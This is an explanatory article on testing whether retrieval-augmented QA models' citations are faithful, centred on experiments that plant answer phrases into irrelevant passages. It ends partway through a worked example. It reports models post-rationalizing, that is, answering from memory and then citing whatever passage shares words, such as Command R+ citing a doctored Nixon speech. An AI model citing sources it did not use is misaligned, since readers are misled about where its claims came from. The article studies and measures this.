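# Distractor-document tests of citation faithfulness in retrieval-augmented question answering

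## What a citation promises and why checking support is not enough

In retrieval-augmented question answering, an application of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents. A search step fetches a few passages that look relevant to the question, and software places them in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. Most such systems also add citations, which are bracketed numbers after a sentence or phrase that each point the reader to one of the passages.

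A citation can point to a passage the model did not use. Language models remember many facts from training (their parametric memory) and can answer many ordinary questions without a passage. A model can produce the answer from memory and then cite whichever passage happens to agree. Checking that the cited passage supports the answer would not reveal this. Distractor-document tests try to catch it. The tester copies a few words of the model's answer into a passage that does not support it, asks the question again, and checks whether the citation has moved to that passage.

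### How a system answers and cites

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, set up a basic version of question answering with citations in a benchmark called ALCE. They split a corpus such as Wikipedia into 100-word passages, retrieved the best matches for each question, and gave the model the top few (at most three to five for models with short contexts), each with a number. The prompt also included an instruction to cite and two worked examples. The model then wrote an answer with citation markers.

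The model generates text from left to right, and it predicts the "[1]" after "The capital of Germany is Berlin" by the same process as the word "Berlin". No component records where the word came from and copies that source into the brackets, so the predicted marker may be wrong.

Other systems write a draft first and attach sources to it in a second pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls this "post-hoc" citation, and calls citing while writing "generation-time" citation. Gao and colleagues tried an extreme post-hoc form, in which ChatGPT answered without any passages and a retrieval model then found the best-matching passage for each sentence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers scored 38.3 for containing the expected facts, compared with 40.4 when the model had five passages to read. Only 26.7% of sentences were fully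 supported by their citations, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages. Since the model did almost as well from memory on questions of this sort, a correct answer is weak evidence that it used any passages it was given.

A citation added after the answer can still point to a passage that shaped it. Cohere, which sells language models, describes one such case in its *RAG Citations* documentation. The default "accurate" mode returns citations only after the entire response, but the passages are in the context throughout. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, whose definitions later work has adopted, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call post-hoc citations unfaithful by design. That is plainly right when the model drafted its answer without any passages, but it seems a bit strong when the model had read some passages and a second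 search happens to return one of them. Faithfulness depends on whether the passage was in the model's context and affected the answer, and the timing of the citation is only a clue to that.

Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation as the first choice for high-stakes uses. On ALCE, their advanced post-hoc method recovered 75% of the reference citations and scored 42% on correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the advanced generation-time method. But all their quality measures compare citations with reference citations or with the content of sources, and none tests whether the model used the sources it cited. The recommendation therefore holds only when it doesn't matter whether the answer came from those sources.

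### Whether origin matters if the passage agrees

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that readers can follow it to where the sentence came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, separate this into two claims, that the passage supports the statement and that the model drew the statement from it. The distinction predates both papers and applies beyond retrieval. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports an output, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that led the model to produce it. They discuss the contributive kind mainly in terms of training data. Vendors also tend to describe citations in terms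 of origin. Anthropic, for example, says its citation feature covers "any claims derived from the source material".

A sceptic could reply that support is enough. Someone who opens the passage and reads that Berlin is the capital of Germany has good evidence for it, wherever the model got the answer. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage which agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power, but this looks like an overstatement for a reader who opens the passage.

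Few readers open the sources an answer cites. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though not as much as relevant ones did. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%.

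A reader who does not check a citation relies on the source's reputation. If an answer cites a medical journal for a number, the reader trusts the number because of the journal. That trust is unwarranted if the model answered from memory. The problem gets worse when retrieved passages disagree. A model with a settled prior can cite the passage that matches it and omit the other, and every citation the reader sees will still look fine.

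### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues first distinguish a *statement*, the text a citation marks, from a *claim*, the full proposition that text stands for. For example, a model asked for the biggest penguin in the world answers that the Emperor Penguin is the "tallest", with a citation on that one word. The statement is "tallest", and the claim is that the Emperor Penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The word "tallest" alone is neither true nor false, so no passage can support it.

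Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had run into the same difficulty. Their test for support is whether an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. One can't apply this test to "He was 25 years old" without first expanding it into a sentence that stands alone, such as "George Harrison was 25 when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out."

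With that in place, take a set of retrieved documents A, a statement s with underlying claim c, and a document a. Wallat and colleagues call the citation of a for s faithful if three things hold:

- a belongs to A, so the model had it in context;
- a supports c;
- a causally affected c.

Citation *correctness* requires only the second condition, while citation *faithfulness* requires all three. The preprint of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defined the support and causation conditions in terms of the statement, and the published version uses the claim instead. Distractor tests depend on this change. Pasting "Emperor penguin" into an unrelated passage adds the statement but not the claim. If support were defined in terms of the statement, a tester would have to argue about whether a passage containing those words supports them.

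The causal condition comes from research on explaining model decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model actually reached its output. A citation that a model writes for its own answer is also an explanation, and it can be entirely convincing yet misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people should not judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

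### Berlin, three ways

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has two documents. Document 1 begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 begins "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers that the capital is Berlin. There are three routes to a citation:

| Case | Cited | Supports the claim | Influenced the claim | Reader sees |
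|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reason | Document 1 | Yes | Yes | Berlin [1] |
| Right for the wrong reason | Document 1 | Yes | No | Berlin [1] |
| Wrong, only the word matches | Document 2 | No | No | Berlin [2] |

The model is right for the right reason if it took the answer from document 1 and cited it. It is right for the wrong reason if it got "Berlin" from training and then cited document 1 after searching for a passage that matches. In the remaining case, it also got the answer from training, but cited document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there.

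*Post-rationalization* means answering first, typically from memory, and then attaching a passage that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the search for this passage may be shallow, for instance a matter of matching words. That would explain how document 2 could be cited. It also means that post-rationalization can produce either a correct or an incorrect citation, depending on which passages contain the matching word.

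The top two rows of the table end in the same output, with the same answer and the same citation number pointing to the same document. Neither a person nor a program given only that output and both documents can tell which row's history produced it.

(Influence without support is possible as well. In another version of the example the retrieved set includes a passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital. A model could use that passage on its way to "Berlin" and cite it, although it does not contain the claim. Such a citation reports part of the origin and still fails the definition.)

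### The support check

Large-scale evaluations of citations usually use an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise establishes the hypothesis. In ALCE, Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE, with the cited passages as the premise and the sentence that cites them as the hypothesis. φ(premise, hypothesis) denotes the model's output, which is 1 for entailed and 0 for not entailed.

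*Citation recall* for a sentence is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and φ returns 1 for all its cited passages joined together. *Citation precision* is scored per citation, and is 1 if the sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence but the other cited passages together do.

Suppose the model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1][2]". The two documents together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. Document 1 entails it alone, so its citation scores 1. Document 2, the night-life passage, does not entail the sentence and can be dropped without losing support, so its citation scores 0 and the average precision of the two citations is one half. The check has thus found the citation that rests only on a shared word. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, it found that about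 half of the answers from the ChatGPT and GPT-4 baselines lacked full support from their citations.

The check cannot show whether a model that wrote "Berlin [1]" read the answer in document 1 or remembered it. The function φ takes only the text of the document and the text of the sentence, which are the same in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. A larger or better-trained entailment model would not help, because the information is missing from the input. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, distinguish the question the check answers, "Could this source support the claim?", from the one it leaves open, "Did this source cause the claim?". Post-rationalization even makes a pass more likely, since a model that searches for a source that agrees with its answer will tend to find one. Abbas and colleagues report that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying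 answers that came from memory.

### Two necessary conditions and one usable test

No single test establishes whether a document caused a claim, so Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that any faithful citation should satisfy. Violating either one is evidence that the citation is unfaithful.

One condition concerns changes to the evidence. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different answer or arrive at the same answer on some other basis, such as another document or its own memory. Now edit document 1 to say that the capital is Hamburg, and suppose the model still answers "Berlin". Perhaps it never used document 1. Or perhaps it did use it the first time, noticed that the edited version clashed with what it knew, and fell back on memory. The condition permits the fallback, and from outside the two look alike. Wallat and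 colleagues conclude that testing this condition directly would take more insight into the model's internal processing than current techniques give. (Abbas and colleagues make edits of this sort anyway, and resolve the ambiguity by definition: an answer that repeats the old value counts as memory.)

The other condition is that adding irrelevant documents to the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. A tester can check this from outside the model, because they control the documents and can see whether the answer or the citation changed. In earlier work on explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg identified the general principle that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.

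An arbitrary irrelevant document would make a feeble test, since a model has little reason to cite a passage about shipbuilding for the capital of Germany. The suspicion is that models match words, so the tester makes the irrelevant passage match. In the Berlin case, the steps would be:

1. Ask the question with the original passages and record the answer, "Berlin [1]".
2. Copy "Berlin" into a passage that says nothing about capitals, and leave document 1 where it is.
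3. Ask again. If the answer is still Berlin, see whether the citation now goes to the passage with the added word.

Copying a word from the statement into an irrelevant passage does not make the passage support the claim, so it remains irrelevant, as the condition requires. Pasting in the whole sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" would make it a supporting passage, which a model could properly cite. Khan and Bhuyan describe the procedure as a swap test, in which a model that relies on meaning should keep its original citation, because the supporting passage is still there, while a model that matches surface strings would be expected to move it. When Wallat and colleagues tried the procedure on Cohere's Command R+, the model added a citation to the altered passage in up to 57% of the cases they could compare.

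Van Dort and Heuss argue that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs, only by looking inside the model. The Berlin table supports this for any single answer. The swap test partly gets around the problem by comparing two answers, but it can only reveal unfaithful citations, not confirm faithful ones. A model that remembers "Berlin" and then reads the passages carefully enough to cite document 1 every time will pass without having used document 1 to reach its answer, so a pass is weak evidence that the model did not answer from memory.

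When a model fails the test, the citation that moved is incorrect, and a support check on the second answer should catch it. The failure matters because it also casts doubt on the first answer's citation, which looked impeccable. This doubt is justified only if the model worked the same way both times, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge their test assumes without verifying. The added word might itself have changed where the model looked for its answer.

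## The first experiment, step by step

Wallat and colleagues tested a single model, Command R+, which they picked because its citations had a fair chance of being faithful. The model has the passages in its context and writes the citations itself, as Cohere specifically trained it to do. The researchers chose not to use systems that answer first and then run a separate search for sources to attach. They compressed the model's 104 billion parameters to 4 bits each so that it would run on one graphics processor.

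Wallat and colleagues took 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia pages answer. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page title at the front of each chunk. For each question they fetched 30 chunks with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. A neural ranking model, ColBERT v2, then reordered the 30, and Command R+ received the top five.

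### How Command R+ writes a cited answer

The experimenters used Cohere's own prompt template. Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+* warns that departing from it may reduce performance, so an unfamiliar prompt can't explain the results. The template tells the model to do four things in order:

1. list the passages that are relevant to the question;
2. list the passages with facts that a good answer should cite;
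3. write the answer without citations;
4. write the answer again, with tags around the words that come from a passage.

The model card's example uses the same penguin question. The model first writes the plain answer, then repeats it with "Emperor Penguin" and "tallest" each tagged as coming from passage 0.

The model therefore writes the whole answer before it adds any citations, although it has the passages in its context while drafting. When it places the tags, it can take the easy shortcut of looking for words that the finished text shares with the handful of passages. Cohere also offers a "fast" mode, in which the model writes the answer only once, with the tags included. Wallat and colleagues used the four-step mode, so their results may not apply to the fast one.

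The tags help a tester because they mark exactly which words each citation covers. The cited statements were short, with a median of 4 tokens. Answers averaged 2.4 sentences and about five citations, and the model cited three of its five passages on average.

Wallat and colleagues say they questioned the model's faithfulness before planting anything, because its citations did not always match the passages it had listed. In 522 answers, the model cited fewer passages in step 4 than it had listed in step 2, and in 12 it cited a passage it had not listed. This seems weak evidence, since the finished answer may not need every passage the model planned to cite.

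### Planting "Carl Weathers"

One of the questions asks who played Apollo Creed in the movie *Rocky*. The test went like this:

1. In the *clean run*, on the original passages, the model answers that Carl Weathers played him, and cites passages 1 and 2 for the words "Carl Weathers".
2. The experimenters copy those two words, the *planted phrase*, to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The chunk happens to break off in the middle of a sentence, so it now ends "at a time when that Carl Weathers". This is the *doctored passage*.
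3. In the *planted run*, they add the doctored passage to the other five and ask the question again.
4. The model names Carl Weathers again, and this time cites passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon speech.

Wallat and colleagues count this as post-rationalization because they assume that a model which cites a passage merely for containing the words did not get its answer there. However, the model still cited passages 1 and 2. The count depends only on whether the doctored passage is cited, so an answer that adds a bad citation to two good ones scores the same as an answer that has only the bad one, even though readers can find the support only from the first.

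The planted phrase was not always an answer to the question, either. Another question was how long Gabby was in a coma in "the choice". Command R+ cited three passages for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for its answer, "three months". Wallat and colleagues give "The Choice" as a typical example of the statements they planted. An extra citation for a title is sloppy, but it hardly suggests that the model answered from memory and attached a source afterwards. The counts below include both answers and phrases like this title.

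### Three kinds of passage

The Nixon speech belongs to the *random* condition, which used passages that BM25 had fetched for another question. In the *relevant but uncited* condition, the phrase went into a passage from the model's five that it had listed as relevant in step 1 but never cited. In the *cited elsewhere* condition, the phrase went into a passage that the answer cited for a different statement.

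| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Statement reappeared | Doctored passage cited | Rate among reappearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited elsewhere | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The third column is there because the model did not always repeat the original statement, which was missing from the new answer in 30% to 37% of cases, depending on the condition. Wallat and colleagues discarded these cases because there was no citation to compare, and because a changed answer might mean that the model had drawn on different parts of its context. The criterion they set out to test also applies only when the answer stays the same.

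The random condition is in some ways the most informative of the three. A model that cited any passage containing the right words would have cited the Nixon speech and passages like it nearly every time, but Command R+ did so in about one case in eight, so matching words were evidently not enough by themselves. The rate was more than four times as high when the words were in a passage the model had already identified as relevant, which suggests that it cited passages that contained the words and also seemed to be on the right subject.

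The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random passage was added as a sixth, at the end of the list, while each of the other doctored passages replaced its original, keeping the total at five. Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth. Most of that difference is presumably because the ranking model put the best passages first, but if Command R+ also tends to cite earlier passages regardless of their content, the random passage's citation rate would be low partly because of its position.

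The 55% in the last row needs more caution. The model had already cited those passages, and Wallat and colleagues did not repeat the planted run with only the phrase removed, so the model might have made some of the 290 citations without the phrase.

### What the 57% measures

Wallat and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that up to 57% of citations "lack faithfulness". They write in the conclusion that up to 57% "of such insertions" result in post-rationalization. The conclusion is closer to what they counted, and the abstract is misleading.

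The figure is 273 out of 476. In each of the 476 cases, the experimenters had picked a passage that the model treated as relevant, added the model's own statement to it, and found the same words in the model's next answer. "Up to" means that this was the highest of three rates; the lowest was 12%. Dividing by all 702 cases, including those where the statement did not reappear, would lower the rate.

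The experiment does not measure what share of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful, because it did not establish whether the model had used the passages behind citations like the original [1] and [2] for Carl Weathers. The share could be far below 57%, because ordinary passages don't have the model's own words added at the end. It could also be higher, because a model that answers from memory can still pass the test by citing the right passages. Abbas and colleagues measured reliance on memory by changing facts in the passages and found it in 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims, but they tested different, much smaller models.

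An accurate summary, though less quotable than the abstract's, is that when Command R+ repeated a statement, 57% of the time it cited a relevant passage that had been doctored to include that statement's words. That is still a poor result for a model that Cohere trained to cite.

### The doctored passage on its own

The test works only if the doctored passage doesn't support the claim. The Nixon speech clearly doesn't, but a relevant passage might. For example, a chunk about the *Rocky* films might discuss Apollo Creed without naming the actor. With "Carl Weathers" added at the end, a reader might reasonably connect the name to the character, and a citation to the chunk could then be faithful.

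The 2024 preprint by Wallat and colleagues had no check for this. For the 2025 version, they took the 679 cases in which the model had cited the doctored passage and asked the questions again with most of the context removed. The model saw all the passages it had originally cited for the statement, one of those picked at random, or the doctored passage alone. They expected the model to repeat the statement often when given the originals and almost never when given only the doctored passage.

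| Condition | Cases | Recovered from all originally cited passages | Recovered from one of them | Recovered from the doctored passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 35 (30%) | 35 (30%) | 18 (16%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 273 | 111 (41%) | 100 (37%) | 57 (21%) |
| Cited elsewhere | 290 | 115 (40%) | 93 (32%) | 40 (14%) |

(The counts are from the paper's bar chart. The running text gives a range of 30–43% for the originally cited passages, slightly wider than the chart supports.)

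Recovery from the original passages was lower than Wallat and colleagues expected, and recovery from the doctored ones was higher. They attribute the low recovery from the originals to the instability of generated text, noting that one irrelevant passage was enough to lose about a third of the statements in the main experiment. Some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful, in which case there is no reason to expect the cited passage to bring the statement back.

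They offer several explanations for the second surprise, including the behaviour they were looking for, in which the model answers from memory and then finds the matching words in the only passage it has. They concede that this process is "not directly observable". Van Dort and Heuss later looked for it inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by tracing which internal components drive the decision to cite. They found that the decision depends heavily on whether the same name occurs in the document and the question. This finding fits the answering-from-memory explanation, but it comes from a different model and prompt.

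The planted phrase may also work as a hint. A model that is asked who played Apollo Creed, and given a Nixon speech that ends in an actor's name, could take the name from the speech. That would be a problem for the experiment, because the doctored passage would have influenced the answer. Citing the passage would still be incorrect, since it doesn't support the claim, but it would not be post-rationalization. Finally, a few of the doctored passages may contain the claim, although a preliminary reading by Wallat and colleagues suggested otherwise.

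The counts don't show which explanation is right. If relevant passages sometimes supported the claim once they had the phrase, recovery should be highest for relevant but uncited passages, and it was. But recovery should also be fairly high for passages cited elsewhere, and it was slightly lower for those than for random passages.

Wallat and colleagues conclude from the gap between the columns that at least most of the doctored passages do not contain the claim. That is probably true, but the check is indirect. It measures whether the model reproduces certain words, which it can do from memory, or fail to do even when the passage plainly contains the claim. Reading a sample of the doctored passages, or running an entailment model over them, would test the conclusion more directly.

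The low numbers in the last column also seem inconsistent with the idea that the model had memorized the answers. If it had memorized "Carl Weathers", it should have given that answer with only the Nixon speech as context, but the statement came back in only 18 of 116 cases in the random condition. The likely explanation is that Command R+ tends not to answer when its passages look useless. It had declined to answer 76 questions in the clean run, when it had all five passages. Asking the same questions with no passages and an instruction to answer from memory would have shown how many of the answers the model had memorized, but the check did not include such a run.

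Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary and say its small scale may limit how far the findings generalize. They treat the recoveries that came from the doctored passage alone as an open question, and ask for larger studies on more models and datasets. Khan and Bhuyan have since repeated the planting on four 7-billion-parameter models and four datasets, and added the control run that the first experiment lacked.

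## Choosing the phrase and the passage to receive it

Whether a doctored passage supports the claim depends on both the phrase and the passage, because the phrase contains part of the claim and the passage may already contain the rest.

### Which words to copy

Wallat and colleagues could copy the words that Command R+ had tagged. But many models produce no such tags, the tags can fall on a title such as "The Choice", and the tester can't control how long the tagged phrases are. The median phrase was four tokens long, but a long enough phrase could state the whole claim.

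Khan and Bhuyan needed another method because their baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not tag words. They prompt the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so each sentence counts as one claim. If any sentence breaks the format, they discard the whole answer, which removed 35 of the baseline's 350 answers on Natural Questions. From each remaining sentence they copy the four consecutive words with the most characters. They tried phrases of two to four words and write that four "minimized bias", but they don't explain which bias or give results for the shorter phrases.

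Their example is the question of who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The baseline model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an extract from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead of passage 1. This is a worse failure than the Carl Weathers case, in which the model kept its two good citations and added a bad one.

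A fixed rule is easy to repeat, and it stops testers from picking whichever phrases give a striking result. But the number of letters in a phrase is unrelated to how much of the claim it states. The table shows the rule applied to three answers, alongside an alternative that picks the longest run of words not found in the question.

| Answer | Four words with the most letters | Longest run of words not in the question |
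|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Berlin | "The capital of Germany" | "Berlin" |
| Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films | "Weathers played Apollo Creed" | "Carl Weathers" |
| Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight | "Heath Ledger plays the", "Ledger plays the Joker" and "Batman: The Dark Knight" (tied) | "Heath Ledger" |

The four-word rule gives a phrase that only repeats the question for Berlin, but for *Rocky* it gives one that nearly states the claim, so a model could properly cite any passage that received it. In the Ledger sentence, three phrases tie at 19 letters, and Khan and Bhuyan used the first. Another of the three, "Ledger plays the Joker", would have made a much less fair test. They do not report how many of their phrases state the claim, and they did not check the flagged cases by hand.

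A bare name is safer because it asserts nothing. If the tester adds "Heath Ledger" to the cartoon summary, the passage contains his name but nothing about him acting. Adding a verb begins an assertion, which the rest of the passage may complete. Khan and Bhuyan write that the doctored passage "shares nothing with the claim except the words we pasted into it", but the cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker. A reader who reaches "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker will probably supply the missing word. The passage still doesn't support the claim, because it never mentions the film, but "plays the" brings it unnecessarily close to doing so.

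The alternative rule gives a bare name in all three rows. For the question about Gabby's coma, it gives the answer, "for three months", whereas Command R+'s tags led to the title. Neither experiment used this rule. It would need to limit the phrase to perhaps three or four words, since a long answer can contain a whole clause of words that are not in the question.

Short phrases also have drawbacks. The receiving passage may already contain a common name, so planting it would change almost nothing. A single word may be less likely to draw a citation than a four-word phrase, so a low citation rate could mean only that the model had little to match. Rates obtained under different rules for choosing the phrase are therefore not directly comparable, and papers need to state the rule alongside the rate.

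### Which passage to put them in

A passage retrieved for another question, such as the Nixon speech, will almost never support the claim, but it makes an easy test. A search for Apollo Creed would rarely return that speech, and a model that ignores it may still cite the wrong passage when every passage is on the right subject. Khan and Bhuyan base their main measure on retrieved passages that the answer did not cite, because this situation occurs constantly in deployed systems.

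Passages that the answer cites for a different claim are harder to find. The answer has to contain at least two claims with different citations, and the baseline's answers on Natural Questions yielded only 69 such items, compared with 371 for uncited passages. The model has also already cited the passage, so the tester must check which claim the new citation belongs to.

An uncited passage may still support the claim, though testers can easily assume that it doesn't. This matters more with Khan and Bhuyan's prompt, which forbids the model to write "[1][2]". If two passages support a claim, the model has to leave one uncited, and the test may then use that one as its distractor.

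Research on search engines suggests how often this could happen. Developers train these systems partly on "hard negatives", passages that look relevant to a question but that nobody has labelled as answering it. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find hard negatives that did answer the question, and GPT-4o to recheck them. This left at least one for 19,199 of 58,568 training questions from Natural Questions, about a third. In an example from another dataset, the question is when the premier professional ice hockey league was established. The passage labelled as correct gives 1997, the year one team was founded, while a supposed negative gives the right year, 1917.

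That third is a share of questions, which averaged nearly 100 hard negatives each, so the share of individual passages is far lower. But a distractor test draws its uncited passages from the top five search results, where further support is most likely.

For 186 of the 499 questions in Khan and Bhuyan's Natural Questions set, all five passages came from a single document. They note that this leaves the model almost no choice about what to cite. It also leaves the tester with poor distractors, since neighbouring passages in an article share a subject and may repeat the same facts. Their other three datasets had no such questions.

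This may be one reason relevant passages received so many more citations than random ones in the first experiment (57% against 12%). That experiment also used Natural Questions, with the page title at the head of each chunk, and adding only the words "Carl Weathers" to a chunk headed "Apollo Creed" gives a reader much of the claim. This is an inference, because Wallat and colleagues did not report how often their passages came from the same page, and their check of the doctored passage on its own did not establish how many supported the claim.

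Work by van Dort and Heuss suggests a different reason. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. They could restore or break the citation by altering the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question, without changing the text. If Command R+ also depends on a name that the document and the question share, a passage about Apollo Creed is more likely to be cited than the Nixon speech, whether or not it supports the answer.

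Some of the 57% were reasonable citations if the first explanation is right, but they were as shallow as they looked if it is the second. Testers could help decide between the two by screening out every passage that supports the claim. If the remaining relevant passages are still cited far more often, shared names become the likelier explanation.

### How to screen a passage for support

The tester should check whether each passage supports the claim before and after adding the phrase. A passage that doesn't support the claim at first may do so once the phrase supplies a missing name.

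Before planting the phrase, testers can check the passage with a procedure that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed in *ARHN* to clean training data for search engines. They give a language model the question and a passage, and tell it to copy, word for word, any part of the passage that answers the question or helps to answer it. If there is none, the model returns a fixed "no answer" reply. They keep a passage as a true negative only if it gets that reply, and they drop borderline passages that contain a partial answer.

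A distractor test can apply the same standard and accept only passages for which the model replies "no answer". Rejections are easy to audit, because a program can confirm that the text the model copied occurs in the passage, and a person can read it in a few seconds. The tester should screen passages before planting the phrase, since the model might otherwise copy out the phrase itself.

After the phrase is planted, an entailment model can check whether the doctored passage establishes the claim. The hypothesis must be the full claim, not just "Carl Weathers", because the passage contains that phrase by design.

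Counting shared words cannot replace either check. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares passages that support a scientific claim with passages that refute one. The words shared by claim and passage, as a fraction of all the distinct words in the two, averaged 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. A trained verifier did better, with an average probability of support of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones. The paper calls this a clean separation, but that seems overstated, because a tester who relied on the verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would probably misjudge many of the refuted claims.

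The planted words can also mislead an automatic judge. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) added sentences to passages that both people and models had rated irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of grouped words. Such sentences raised the ratings that some models gave, although Qwen-3-8B mostly still rated the passages irrelevant. When the researchers inserted the query itself, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the passages the top rating.

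Stronger judges seem to resist this. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted queries or their keywords into unrelated and nonsensical passages, and GPT-4o rated at most 1% of them as highly relevant in any set-up. Both papers tested relevance judgments using words from the query, whereas a distractor test needs judgments of support and usually plants words from the answer. A sensible precaution is to check how often the intended judge accepts doctored passages that plainly do not support the claim.

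Human readers also make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human judges with language models on answers from 45 submissions to a shared evaluation. The two groups disagreed mainly about partial support. Some human judges also read carelessly and marked fully supporting passages as giving no support. That mistake is more damaging to a distractor test because it lets a supporting passage through. When a second person and a different model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

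Neither a person nor a model is a sufficient screen alone. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three human assessors on 670 question-passage pairs and found only modest agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). I would be cautious about any screen that treats the verdicts of either as final.

 

A workable rule is to use both and reject a passage if either finds full or partial support. Wrongly rejecting a passage loses one item, while wrongly accepting one counts a legitimate citation as a bad one. GPT-4o made the less harmful mistake when it flagged a passage about a third magazine as an answer to a question asking which of two named magazines was about food.

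Strict screening changes the sample by removing the passages closest to the claim. Those that remain may be cited less often simply because they are further from the subject, so anyone who reports a rate should also report how many passages the screen rejected.

### Where the phrase and the passage go

Both planting experiments put the phrase at the end of the passage. This is simple but risky when the passages are fixed-length chunks, which often break off mid-sentence. Adding the name to the Nixon chunk only produced nonsense, but adding it to a chunk that ended "Apollo Creed, played by" would have produced a statement of the claim.

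Always using the end also mixes the effect of the phrase with the effect of its position, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. Tamber and Lin's results on search suggest that position could matter, and that its effect depends on the model. They inserted a query into unrelated passages and measured how often the passage reached the top five results:

| Model | Query at the start | In the middle | At the end |
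|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5-base | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| E5, unsupervised version | 18% | 3% | 37% |

These models rank passages and do not write citations, so their numbers can't be applied to citation tests. The numbers are still a good reason not to assume that one position represents all of them. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted query words at random positions. For a distractor test, the tester can likewise choose at random between the start, the end and the gaps between sentences, and record the choice for each item. Inserting the phrase only at sentence boundaries keeps it from accidentally completing a broken sentence.

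Editing a retrieved passage in place is the cleanest option, because the two contexts then differ only by the phrase. Wallat and colleagues instead added a foreign passage at the end, as a sixth. Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with the foreign one, which keeps the number at five and lets the position vary. Replacement seems better than addition, though it still changes both the passage and the phrase. Whether the doctored passage is edited or foreign, the remaining passages should keep their order, since order may affect citations by itself.

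The genuine source must stay in the context, unedited. Without it, a model may move its citation only because the original source is gone. Both experiments kept the passages that the model had originally cited for the claim, but a cited passage does not necessarily support the claim. The tester should also run the entailment model on the original citation and drop the item if that citation fails, because the model being tested then has no correct citation to keep.

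### Building one item

The Ledger question can serve as a worked example. Passages 1 and 4 below are real. Khan and Bhuyan did not print passages 2, 3 and 5, so those are invented to show how a passage can fail.

1. The claim is "Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight [1]". It is a single sentence with one citation, and it makes sense on its own. Accept.
2. Passage 1 reports that Ledger played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film *The Dark Knight*. It supports the claim and can stay as the genuine source. Accept.
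3. "Ledger plays the Joker" states most of the claim. Reject. "Batman: The Dark Knight" only repeats the question. Reject. "Heath Ledger plays the" invites the reader to add "Joker". Reject. "Heath Ledger" is the answer and asserts nothing. Accept.
4. Passage 2 is about the award Ledger won for playing the Joker in the film, so it already supports the claim. Reject. Passage 5 lists actors from superhero films and already contains his name. Reject.
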